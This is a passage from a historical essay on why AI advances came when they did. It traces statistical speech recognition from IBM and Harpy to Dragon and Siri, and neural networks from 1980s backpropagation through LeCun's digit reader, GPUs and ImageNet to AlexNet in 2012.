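P(A|W) is the acoustic model, which gives the probability that certain words produce a certain sound. IBM's program cut a recording into hundredths of a second and gave each slice one of 200 labels. For each word it had a hidden Markov model, a chain of states that stand roughly for successive parts of the word. Each state has a probability of producing each label and a probability of lasting for another slice, which allows for slow and fast speakers. The states are "hidden" because the program has to infer them from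 the labels. To train the model, a computer starts with rough probabilities, estimates which states produced each slice in recordings of known sentences, uses those estimates to recalculate the probabilities, and repeats.

P(W), the probability that someone would say those words, comes from the language model. IBM calculated it by multiplying the probabilities of each word given the two words before it. If "too many" occurs 1,000 times in a large body of text and "people" follows it 80 times, the probability of "people" after "too many" is 0.08. A three-word sequence that never occurred in the text would get a probability of zero, so the program could never recognise it. The group therefore blended the probabilities for three-word sequences with those for pairs and single words.

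Suppose that someone says "too many" but swallows the vowel in "many". With invented numbers, and only pairs of words for simplicity, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | Acoustic model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| too many | 0.02 | 0.0005 × 0.05 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| two many | 0.02 | 0.001 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| too mini | 0.03 | 0.0005 × 0.00001 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

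"Too mini" fits the sound best but ranks last because it is so rare in writing. "Too" and "two" sound identical, so only the language model can tell them apart. *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, 1987) reports that IBM's system had no trouble with "Twenty two people are too many to speak to".

The program still has to find the best sentence, and the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, as in Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10³⁷ sentences of ten words. The program can avoid checking them all because, in this model, the probability of the next word depends only on the two before it. If two partial sentences account for the same stretch of sound and end in the same two words, nothing that comes later can change which is better, so the program can drop the worse one.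 The work then grows only in proportion to the length of the recording. A computer ten times faster therefore lets a speech program process ten times as much speech, while a chess program gains only about one step of looking ahead.

### The ARPA project and Harpy

ARPA began a five-year programme on speech in 1971. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists its goals. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted subject, and misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences. It could use about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. The planners had in mind a 100-MIPS computer, about a hundred times as fast as the PDP-10 that the researchers used.

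A study group under Allen Newell had advised researchers to combine six levels of knowledge, from raw sound to meaning. Hearsay-I, which Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1972, followed this advice. It had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which posted their guesses to a shared store and checked one another's guesses. When the subject was chess, the meaning module rejected moves that made no sense in the current position.

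James Baker, a graduate student there, put all the levels into a single hidden Markov model and had the program search every path through it. He called it Dragon and first demonstrated it in April 1974. Many experts doubted this statistical approach. Linguists knew that such a simple model could not describe English, and AI researchers did not expect it to capture meaning. Over a range of tasks, though, Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong, compared with 69 percent for Hearsay-I. But it was 5 to 10 times slower, taking between 14 and 50 million instructions for each second of speech.

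Bruce Lowerre, another student, combined the best features of both programs in Harpy. At each step Harpy kept only the best path and those close behind it, a technique called beam search. Neighbouring words blend into each other, and Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), explains that Harpy reduced computation by applying the rules for this once, when it built its network of allowed sentences, instead of repeatedly during recognition. Harpy had Dragon's single network but matched sounds against stored templates and left out the probabilities of moving between states, so it was close to the statistical method but not a pure example of it.

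Harpy met the goals in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood 5 percent of sentences. Each second of speech needed about 28 million instructions, or about half a minute on a PDP-10, and each sentence cost about $5 to process. The project's steering committee, in *Speech understanding systems* (1977), reported 91 percent sentence accuracy with five speakers.

Better programming accounted for much of this. Hearsay-II, the successor to Hearsay-I, used the same vocabulary and grammar as Harpy, but it ran 2 to 20 times slower and misunderstood 16 percent of sentences. Some more hardware was also available. For some tasks, one researcher got a version of Harpy to run faster than people speak by using Carnegie Mellon's experimental computer with several processors.

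That did not make Harpy useful, because its users could say only the sentences its grammar allowed. Jelinek thought the project had set itself an easy problem. He measured difficulty by perplexity, roughly the number of words a program must choose between at each point, and put the project's grammar at about 2, compared with 7 for the artificial sentences IBM was using. His figure may not apply to Harpy, because his sample sentences are about ships, whereas Reddy says Harpy's task was retrieving documents. Jelinek also called Dragon clearly the best of the systems, but Harpy did better on Reddy's figures, and IBM, where Jelinek worked, had hired Dragon's developer, Baker.

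### How fast was IBM's system?

According to Jelinek, IBM feared that computers would soon be fast enough for everything its customers wanted and that sales would dry up. Somebody suggested speech recognition because it would need a great deal of computing, and IBM formed a group to work on it in 1972.

The group began with artificial sentences read aloud in a soundproof room. Around 1978 it turned to real office correspondence, which needed a model of ordinary English. The linguist Stan Petrick had told his colleagues, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar", but he never did. The group instead counted sequences of three words, as the computer designer John Cocke had suggested.

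To simplify the task, IBM limited the vocabulary to 5,000 words, asked speakers to pause after every word, and trained the acoustic model separately for each user. Jelinek had promised his managers that the system would keep up with the speaker by 1984, and he wrote that the group kept the promise by using IBM's array processors, which do arithmetic on long lists of numbers. But Haigh, in his Communications of the ACM column on the winter years, writes that in 1984 a mainframe took all night to process each sentence.

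The two accounts can't describe the same program on the same equipment. Ten hours for a five-second sentence is about 7,000 times slower than speech, and no computer improved that much in a year or two. IBM's publications support Jelinek on the date, since the group gave a conference paper on a "real-time" dictation system in March 1985. According to an abstract from the same period, *Speech recognition by statistical methods*, the system ran on an IBM personal computer, and the small vocabulary and the pauses made that speed possible. Haigh's figure may belong to an earlier version, or to a research program that ran on an ordinary mainframe without the shortcuts, but neither account settles this.

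The measurements from 1987 are clearer. IBM built its system, Tangora, from a PC AT with extra signal-processing cards. Averbuch and colleagues found that the 5,000-word version took 0.84 seconds to process each second of speech and the 20,000-word version took 0.94 seconds. The error rates were 2.9 and 5.4 percent, on sentences chosen to fit each vocabulary. All seven test speakers belonged to the research group, and each had first spent about 20 minutes reading 100 sentences to the machine. Visitors could see it work, but users had to dictate one word at a time, which was slow and tiring, and most offices already had typists.

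### Sphinx II, Dragon and Siri

Eliminating the pauses and the 20 minutes of reading took more computing and more recordings. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx of 1987 accepted connected speech from speakers it had not been trained on. Its successor, Sphinx II, had a vocabulary of several thousand words. Moravec reports that it ran in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry, which made the equipment more than a hundred times as fast as a PDP-10, but he gives no time per sentence. He cites speech recognition as one example of AI keeping pace with hardware.

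Baker and his wife Janet, who had both worked at IBM in the 1970s, founded Dragon Systems in 1982 with the long-term goal of dictation in connected speech. Their product, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, went on sale in 1997 after 15 years of development. The company aimed to build the best recogniser that could keep up with a speaker on the desktop computers of the day, so it simplified known algorithms until they ran fast enough, and did so again for each new generation of computers. Baker and his co-authors write in their history that the product did not owe its success to new algorithms with fewer errors. Faster computers therefore determined how good the product could be, but only because the company had simplified the algorithms enough to run on them.

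IBM sold a similar product, ViaVoice Gold. Speech Technology's *The Next Level For Speech* reports that the program took dictation at up to 100 words a minute without pauses and had a 22,000-word vocabulary that the user could expand to 64,000. By the late 1990s the better systems added new words as people used them, so vocabulary size hardly mattered to the user.

| System | Vocabulary and speech | Hardware | Computing time |
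|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, 1976 | 1,011 words, connected, fixed grammar | PDP-10, just under 1 MIPS | About 30 seconds per second of speech |
| IBM's Tangora, 1987 | 20,000 words, with pauses | PC AT with four sets of signal-processing cards | 0.94 seconds per second of speech |
| Sphinx II, 1992 | Several thousand words, connected, any speaker | 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry | Not given |
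| Dragon NaturallySpeaking, 1997 | Large and expandable, connected | Home computer | Kept up with the speaker |
| Siri, 2011 | Nearly unlimited, connected, any speaker | Data centres, reached by phone | A few hundred milliseconds' delay |

Siri's speech recognition came from Nuance, which had acquired Dragon's product. Huang and colleagues thought that a phone of that time probably had enough computing power and memory to recognize speech itself, and were surprised that it did not. Running the program on a company's own servers also added every request to the company's stock of recorded speech. They judged that the leading firms' advantage came mostly from this kind of data, which the firms used to keep updating their models.

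### The text in IBM's legal files

A language model also needs a large amount of text, which faster computers could not supply. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion possible three-word sequences, and the model needs reliable counts for the ones people use. In the 1970s almost all English text was on paper. IBM gathered what it could from various places, then found a much larger source in its own legal department. According to the Communications of the ACM column, the company had transcribed documents into 100 million machine-readable words while defending itself against antitrust cases.

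Even 100 million words could contain fewer than one in a thousand of the possible three-word sequences, although most of the rest are nonsense. A typist working at 60 words a minute would need about 14 working years to enter that much text. A large company could have paid for this at any time, but nobody had proposed typing so much text for a speech program before there was evidence that it would help. IBM got the text as a by-product of a lawsuit, much as firms filled their databases from orders and invoices that clerks were already producing.

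Other groups had no such lawsuit to supply them with text. In 1987 Jelinek asked DARPA to organise a large American collection. He thought IBM itself should not own it, because publishers would charge such a rich company too much for the rights. His request led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, based at the University of Pennsylvania, which distributed recordings and text to researchers everywhere. To train Sphinx II, Carnegie Mellon collected hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers, whom it rewarded with pizza and ice cream.

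### Separating the causes

A few results isolate the effect of better modelling. In about 1980, Bahl and colleagues at IBM tested their program on sentences from laser patents, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Changes to the system cut the word error rate from 33.1 to 8.9 percent, although a faster computer may have made the changes easier to try.

The Tangora tests come closest to isolating the effect of hardware. Averbuch and colleagues ran the 5,000-word and 20,000-word systems on the same 100 sentences. The smaller system got 10.2 percent of the words wrong and the larger one 5.4 percent. The smaller vocabulary lacked 106 of the 1,698 words in the test, so that system's error rate could not have been below 6.2 percent. The larger vocabulary required twice as many sets of processing cards and an extra box to hold them, but no more speech from the user, because the acoustic model was made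 of sounds that many words share. For sentences that used only the 5,000 common words, the larger vocabulary raised the error rate by 0.7 percentage points.

Speech recognisers went from handling one known speaker to handling any speaker mainly because of data. Huang and colleagues say that the key to Sphinx was training on speech from many more people. Sphinx II also benefited from a better model, in which similar sounds share adjustable numbers, so that each number is set using more examples. IBM also had too many cases to train separately, because a vowel sounds different depending on its neighbours, and 50 basic sounds in every possible context give 125,000 cases. The IBM group wrote a procedure that grouped similar contexts into a smaller number of classes.

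More data could also make a more complex model unnecessary. Jelinek recalls that his group improved its language model with decision trees, which sort the preceding words by a series of yes-or-no questions. He thought the gain did not justify the complication, particularly once enormous amounts of text were available on the internet. Adding the parts of speech of the preceding words didn't help at all.

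Slow hardware explains why speech products came late better than it explains how accurate they became. Researchers had run the statistical method on slow computers and shown that it beat the alternative, the kind of demonstration McCarthy had asked Moravec for in vision. Products then had to wait until an affordable machine could keep up with a speaker. But a PDP-10 a thousand times faster would not have been enough to produce Dragon NaturallySpeaking in 1976, because nobody yet had the recordings, the text or the methods for sharing model parameters between similar sounds. Some of these might have come sooner with faster machines, since researchers collect large amounts of data only when they can process it.

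### Translation from parallel text

In the late 1980s Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and others in IBM's group applied the same formula to translation. To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E that maximises P(F|E) × P(E). The language model P(E) again comes from counting English text. Estimating P(F|E) requires sentences that people have already translated, and the group used the debates of the Canadian parliament, which were published in both English and French. At first the program treats every French word in a sentence as equally likely to correspond to every English word in its translation. Over thousands of sentences, "chien" often appears where the translation contains "dog", so the program raises the probability that the two words correspond.

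Yngve had told ALPAC in the 1960s that basic knowledge was missing, but IBM's program contained no hand-written French grammar. It needed existing translations, which Canada had produced because of its rules on official languages. Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992) reported an error rate of 15 percent and no plan to develop a commercial system. Asked how he would fix the errors, Mercer replied, "I don't know whether MT will be a success or not." He and Brown soon left for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. The introduction to their talk *Oh, yes, everything’s right on schedule, Fred* (Brown and Mercer, 2013) traces Google Translate and Microsoft Translator back to this work.

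Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested the value of text directly in their 2001 paper *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. The task was to use the surrounding words to choose between words that people confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". They trained four learning methods on one million to one billion words, at a time when researchers had usually worked with a million or fewer. All four methods were still improving at a billion words, and the gain from more text was larger than the differences between the methods. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided their time and money between designing algorithms and collecting text.

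Their task was unusually favourable to this conclusion. A writer who types "too many" has already supplied the right answer, so a billion words of ordinary text gave them a vast number of free worked examples. Pictures, as Brooks complained, need people to label them. Computing power still mattered. A billion words take up about six gigabytes, which fitted on an inexpensive hard disc in 2001, while the PDP-10 that speech researchers used in 1976 had four megabytes of memory.

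## Neural networks: from the 1980s method to the 2012 result

Speech researchers let their programs learn from examples, but people still decided what the programs should count, such as sequences of three words. A neural network with several layers can also learn which features of a picture or a sound matter. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described backpropagation, a practical way to train such networks, in *Nature*. Few people working on photographs used it until October 2012, when Hinton and two of his students won the field's main contest by a wide margin. They used the 1986 method with some refinements, so the 26-year wait was not due to the lack of a basic idea.

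### How a layered network learns

A unit in Rosenblatt's Perceptron multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and switched on if the total passed a threshold. The smallest task such a unit cannot do is XOR, in which it should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the weights are a and b and the threshold is t. When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t cannot be negative. Each input alone must switch the unit on, so a and b must both be larger than t. But then a + b is also larger than t, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. No weights work, so more computing time would not help.

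A layer of hidden units between input and output solves the problem. One hidden unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit switches on only when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off. Automatically finding weights that do this is hard because the examples give only the correct output, not what the hidden units should do.

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. For example, a network might have one input, one hidden unit and one output, where the input is 1 and the correct output is also 1. The weight into the hidden unit is 0.5, so the unit receives 0.5. It applies the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and gets 0.622. The weight from the hidden unit to the output is 0.8, so the output is 0.8 × 0.622 = 0.498, which is 0.502 too low.

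The calculation then runs backwards. A small increase in the output weight raises the output by 0.622 times as much, so this weight's share of the error is 0.502 × 0.622 = 0.312. The hidden weight affects the output only through the hidden unit, so its share is the error times the output weight times the slope of the sigmoid at that point, or 0.502 × 0.8 × 0.235 = 0.094. Training adds a fraction of its share to each weight. If that fraction is a half, the weights become 0.956 and 0.547, and the output rises from 0.498 to 0.606. The computer repeats this many times for every example.

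Without backpropagation, a researcher could change one weight at a time and rerun the network to see whether the error fell, which takes one run per weight. Backpropagation finds which way to change every weight with about three times the computation of a single run. In 1989 Yann LeCun of Bell Labs spent three days training a network with 9,760 weights to read handwritten digits, which would have taken about 27 years if he had tested one weight at a time.

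Several people had found backpropagation before 1986. Hinton described this history in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Control theorists had a linear version in the late 1960s, and Paul Werbos published what was probably the first proper version in his 1974 thesis. Hinton, Rumelhart and Williams reinvented it in 1981 without knowing of Werbos's work, then dropped it because it did badly on the first problem they tried. Hinton went back to it in 1985 and found that it worked.

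### Why most researchers gave it up

In the small example, the error signal shrank to about a fifth of its size (0.8 × 0.235) on its way back through the hidden unit. If every layer shrank it that much, only about one ten-millionth would remain after ten layers, and the earliest weights would hardly change. The loss is usually milder in real networks, because each layer has many units whose signals add up. But the signal still tended to shrink, because the slope of the sigmoid is never more than 0.25 and researchers usually started with small weights. Large starting weights can instead make the signal grow. With a weight of 8, a layer could double it, and ten such layers would make it about a thousand times larger.

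By the late 1990s, Hinton said, most serious machine-learning researchers had abandoned backpropagation, although banks used it to detect credit-card fraud and psychologists used it to model the mind. Many researchers turned to support vector machines, which compare a new example with the training examples and learn only how much each comparison should count. They therefore have a single layer of adjustable weights, like the Perceptron. They took less expertise to use than deep networks, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. They were a sensible choice for the problems researchers could study at the time.

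In 1995 Larry Jackel, who ran the Bell Labs group where LeCun worked, bet Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, that by 2000 there would be a theory explaining why big networks worked. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using them. Both men lost their bets. Hinton concluded that the obstacle had been "a practical limitation not a theoretical one".

### Digits, ZIP codes and cheques

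Neural networks reached ordinary life in the 1990s, in a job small enough for the computers of the time. The US Postal Service wanted machines that could read handwritten ZIP codes, and it gave Bell Labs examples. LeCun trained his 1989 network on 7,291 images of single digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1* lists his workstation as a SUN-4/260 with a 16.67 MHz processor and 64 megabytes of memory.

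The network misread 5 percent of the test digits, too many for sorting mail, so its designers let it reject some digits. The website A History of AI reports that the system rejected 9 percent of digits as too ambiguous and misread 1 percent of the rest. If rejections and errors occur at random, such a system could read about 62 percent of five-digit ZIP codes without help, and about 5 percent of those would be wrong. Clerks could read the codes with rejected digits.

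After field trials, the manufacturer NCR built the Bell Labs technology into its cheque-reading machines in 1996, according to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the winter years. At one point the technology read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

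To be useful to a bank, a neural network only had to read amounts more cheaply than clerks did. The task was manageable because it had ten categories, the pictures were tiny, labelled examples were available, and a clerk could catch the doubtful cases. LeCun and others then tried larger and more complicated pictures, with poor results. Early networks were therefore limited to narrow tasks, but they were used in products for those tasks sixteen years before the 2012 contest.

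### Repeating 1989 on a laptop

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, rebuilt LeCun's network with modern software. Training had taken three days in 1989. It took about 90 seconds on his MacBook Air, roughly 3,000 times faster, without using the laptop's graphics processor. A data-centre GPU was slower than the laptop because the network was too small to use its full capacity.

The original digits were probably lost, so Karpathy took the same number of images from a later collection, MNIST, and shrank them to the same size. His copy of LeCun's network made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. He then added modern methods one after another.

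| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| Error measure designed for choosing among categories | 87 |
| Plus a modern rule for the size of each weight change | 72 |
| Plus copies of the digits shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Plus dropout and rectified units | 32 |
| 1989 methods with 50,000 training digits instead of 7,291 | 54 |
| Modern methods with 50,000 training digits | 24 |

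Modern methods cut the mistakes by about 60 percent with the same network size and the same digits. The additional training would have taken LeCun nearly 12 days instead of three, which he could have managed. More data alone cut the mistakes by about a third. The two gains overlap because shifting the digits, randomly switching off units (dropout) and adding more examples all stop a network from memorising its examples.

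The methods of 1989 therefore held the digit reader back more than the hardware did. But Karpathy knew which changes would work. A Bell Labs researcher who had to discover them would have waited up to 12 days for the result of each attempt, while Karpathy waited a few minutes. At that rate, one workstation could run about 30 attempts a year. Karpathy also ran out of easy improvements, and thought any further large gain would need a bigger network, and so a more powerful computer than anyone had in 1989.

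### Hinton's four causes

Hinton has attributed the delay to labelled data sets that were too small, computers that were too slow, poor choices of starting weights, and the wrong kind of unit. In his 2012 lecture he said the data sets were hundreds of times too small and the computers thousands of times too slow. Teaching slides from the University of Waterloo attribute larger figures to him, thousands of times for data and millions for computers.

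The figures depend on the goal, and the natural comparison is between LeCun's digit reader and AlexNet, the network that won in 2012. Training a network on an image takes about three times as much calculation as running it on that image once. LeCun's network used about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions to read a digit, and its training involved 167,693 presentations of a digit, or about 64 billion FLOP in total. AlexNet needs about 0.7 billion multiplications and as many additions for each picture, and its training went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, or about 470 million billion FLOP in total. AlexNet's training therefore took about 7 million times as much calculation and used 165 times as many labelled pictures. This comparison supports the higher figure for computing and the lower one for data.

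### What graphics cards changed

A GPU's small processors do the same arithmetic on different parts of a game's picture. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be divided up in the same way. Meanwhile, ordinary processors had stopped getting much faster because higher clock speeds produced too much heat.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, tested a GTX 280 games card with 240 cores against a good two-core processor. They trained deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled examples. The card was 12 to 72 times faster, and its advantage grew with network size. For a network with 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the two-core processor took more than a day. Raina and colleagues estimated that the card would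 cut the training time for a four-layer network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. The networks they found in earlier papers had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers on the graphics card took about 20 milliseconds, but the arithmetic took only 0.5 percent of that time. The computer spent the rest moving the numbers to the card and back. To get the speedup, Raina and colleagues had to keep the weights on the card permanently and send the examples in large batches. They measured time, not accuracy, so their results show that bigger networks had become practical, but not that they were better.

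Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested whether plain backpropagation failed on deep networks or just needed more time. Many researchers believed it failed and had invented complicated substitutes. This was hard to test on an ordinary processor, where one large run could take months. The group trained five networks on MNIST's 60,000 digits with the same model of gaming graphics card that Raina's group had used, which ran backpropagation 40 times faster than their ordinary processor.

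| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test errors (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 49 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 46 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 41 |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 35 |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 44 |

The five-layer network beat the best published result, which was 39 errors. Training it at a fortieth of the speed would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues note that processors were at least 20 times slower in the late 1990s, when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST. At that speed, the same training would have taken about ten years. They suggest that advances in hardware might matter more than advances in algorithms.

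Their experiment supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the plain network clearly matched more elaborate methods. The difference between 35 and 39 errors in 10,000 is too small to be sure that it was better. The network also needed a borrowed technique that put human knowledge about handwriting into the data. Before every training pass, the computer rotated, stretched and warped each digit to imitate natural variation, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. In a follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reduced the errors to 31 by combining several networks.

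### Starting weights and the shape of a unit

Hinton's other two causes look weaker, at least for networks of moderate depth. Cireşan's group drew its starting weights at random from a narrow range around zero and used S-shaped units, which together are supposed to make the error signal vanish. Their nine-layer network still classified 99.56 percent of the digits correctly, though training took 108 hours on a fast graphics card. In 1989 LeCun had already set the range of his network's starting weights according to the number of inputs to each unit, so a partial fix for poor starting weights was available when deep networks fell from favour.

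In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found that training each layer separately on unlabelled data before applying backpropagation was a more thorough fix. The method revived interest in deep networks, but it was slow, and Raina's group needed a GPU to run it. By 2012 researchers with plenty of labelled pictures could skip the layer-by-layer training.

A rectified unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever the unit is on, so the error signal does not shrink as it passes back through the unit, and the computer does not have to calculate a curve. When Karpathy put these units into the 1989 network and changed nothing else, he saw no substantial improvement. But AlexNet's designers found that a small network with rectified units learned a set of simple photographs to a given accuracy six times faster than one with S-shaped units. This suggests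 that the main drawback of S-shaped units was wasted computing power. Replacing them was like using a computer six times faster, which mattered most when a training run took a week.

### Fourteen million labelled pictures

The digit researchers could stretch 60,000 images by warping them, but warping can't produce pictures of new kinds of object. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher who had just moved to Princeton, began collecting a picture set that would cover nearly every kind of object. She took some 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and used Google's image search to find candidate pictures. People then had to check the pictures, which Li and her student Jia Deng calculated would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years.

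Amazon had recently opened Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone could pay people around the world small sums for small tasks. Li's group hired workers there and finished the final set, ImageNet, in two years. Three people looked at each of its 14 million pictures. The project used up nearly all of her research budget, and a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far".

Understanding AI points out that LeCun could not have obtained such pictures in the 1990s at any reasonable cost. They came from the web, a search engine and a global market in piecework. Cheap computers and networks made all three possible, but none of them was an increase in the computing power available to AI researchers.

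From 2010 Li ran an annual contest on a subset of 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, but the 2011 winner was barely better than the 2010 one. These methods could not make use of such a large data set, and Li began to wonder whether her bet on it had failed.

### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all then at the University of Toronto, entered the 2012 ImageNet competition and described their network, AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. AlexNet has 60 million weights. The first of its five convolutional layers processes the image, and each later one works on the patterns that the previous layer detected. Three further layers combine the results into a score for each of the 1,000 categories.

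To keep a network with so many weights from memorising the pictures, they trained it on random crops and mirror images, and used dropout in two of the last three layers. For each training picture, dropout switches off a random half of the units in a layer, so the network cannot depend on one particular combination of units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, which Nvidia sold to game players for about $500 each. The network was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one card, so Krizhevsky split it across both. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto entry got 15.3 percent wrong and the runner-up 26.2 percent. The Toronto entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but even a single network got only about 18 percent wrong.

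AlexNet closely resembled LeCun's networks from the 1990s. His 1998 document reader had seven layers and 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet, and was too small for photographs. The 1989 workstation would have needed about 60,000 years to train AlexNet at the speed it reached on digits, and the uncompressed contest pictures would have filled its two discs more than a hundred times. Even at its peak speed of about 800 million FLOP a second, a four-processor Cray X-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of the mid-1980s, would have taken about 19 years.

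By 1997 one computer was, in principle, fast enough to train AlexNet in under a week. ASCI Red, which the US government had built to simulate nuclear weapons, could do slightly more than a trillion FLOP a second, about the rate that AlexNet's two GPUs achieved in practice. It cost tens of millions of dollars, and no one would have lent it to a graduate student for a method that most of the field had abandoned. Enough computing power therefore existed for the fifteen years before 2012, but it was too expensive until GPUs cut the price to about $1,000.

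Large companies could also spread the work across many ordinary machines. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled pictures from the internet. The training took three days on 1,000 of Google's machines, with 16,000 processor cores in total.

Measurements by Raina's and Cireşan's groups suggest that GPUs trained AlexNet 40 to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor could have, not hundreds of times faster, as is sometimes said. A week's run on GPUs would then have taken most of a year on an ordinary processor. Nobody would have won the 2012 contest without GPUs, because the designers needed many trial runs before the final one.

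Speech researchers, unlike vision researchers, already had large collections of labelled recordings. In 2009 Hinton and two students took neural networks to Microsoft for a summer project. According to Metz, within months they matched a speech system that the company had developed for more than a decade. Hinton's group trained its speech networks on Nvidia cards that year. Where the data already existed, deep networks caught up as soon as GPUs became easy to program, but in vision they caught up only after ImageNet was also available.

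### Modern networks on antique computers

Hobbyists have recently tried the reverse of Karpathy's experiment, running modern designs on old machines. In 2026 the programmer dbrll published *ATTN/11*, a tiny transformer for the PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. The transformer is the design behind today's large language models. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) gives the programmer's name as Damien. His network has 1,216 weights and learns to reverse a string of digits. According to daily.dev's summary, it needs 32 kilobytes of memory and trains in 5.5 minutes on a real PDP-11/34A.

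Dave Plummer, a retired Microsoft developer, later ran it on his own 47-year-old machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11*. An earlier program by rahen, *XORTRAN*, learns XOR by backpropagation on the IBM 1130, a computer from 1965. Training is estimated to take about 30 minutes, but nobody has measured it because the available machine did not fully work.

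These programs show that computers of the 1960s and 1970s were physically able to run backpropagation. They also show how much a programmer gains from already knowing a design that works. BestHub's *Training a Transformer on a 1970s PDP‑11 Takes Only 5.5 Minutes* says that the first version would have needed about 6.5 hours. The programmer cut that to minutes by choosing a separate learning rate for each layer, and he worked out his design on a modern computer before writing it in PDP-11 code. A researcher in 1975 would have had neither the transformer design, which dates from 2017, nor a quick way to test it.

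The demonstrations provide very little evidence about useful networks. Reversing digits takes one line of ordinary code, and AlexNet has about 50,000 times as many weights as the PDP-11 transformer. In *MacMind*, hammer32 trained another 1,216-weight network on a 1989 Macintosh to put numbers into a fixed new order, which also takes only a few lines of code. Running a larger, already trained model is easier than training it, but still slow. Feedbagel's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters* reports about 60 seconds for each token, the short piece of text that such a model produces at a time. At that rate, a short paragraph of 100 tokens would take about 100 minutes.

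LeCun's digit reader is a better test of what the old machines could have done, because banks and post offices had a use for it. Training it took about 32 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition. If a PDP-10 spent ten instructions on each pair, training would have taken about four days on the whole machine, or roughly six weeks on a tenth of it. The PDP-10 was slow but not hopeless for this, and Werbos had described the method in 1974. In the 1970s, the shortage of people who knew of the method and wanted to try it held back digit reading more than the shortage of computing power did.

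### The perceptron dispute and the textbooks

Part of the reason is how the field defined itself. Hidden layers avoid the limits that Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. But Rosenblatt had died by the mid-1970s, while Minsky, Simon and Newell were among the most powerful people in AI and believed that intelligence consisted of manipulating symbols. In his Communications of the ACM column on the boom, Haigh examines seven AI textbooks published from 1971 to 1977. All eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and Minsky had supervised the doctorates of three.

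Patrick Winston of MIT specialised in machine learning and vision, but his textbook, the most widely adopted of these, never mentioned neural networks. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich took two sentences to dismiss attempts to build learning programs from random networks, writing that "none of them have met with any degree of success". So two years after Hinton's group first tried backpropagation, textbooks were teaching students that the question was settled.

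The work went on in psychology and engineering departments. The dispute was fading by 1995, when Russell and Norvig's new textbook gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters. Neglect may well have delayed the field by the decade from Werbos's thesis to 1986, and digit readers might have arrived earlier without it. But neglect is a poor explanation for the years after 1986. In the 1990s thousands of researchers knew how to train a layered network, and most stopped because their results on larger problems were disappointing.

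### The hardware lottery

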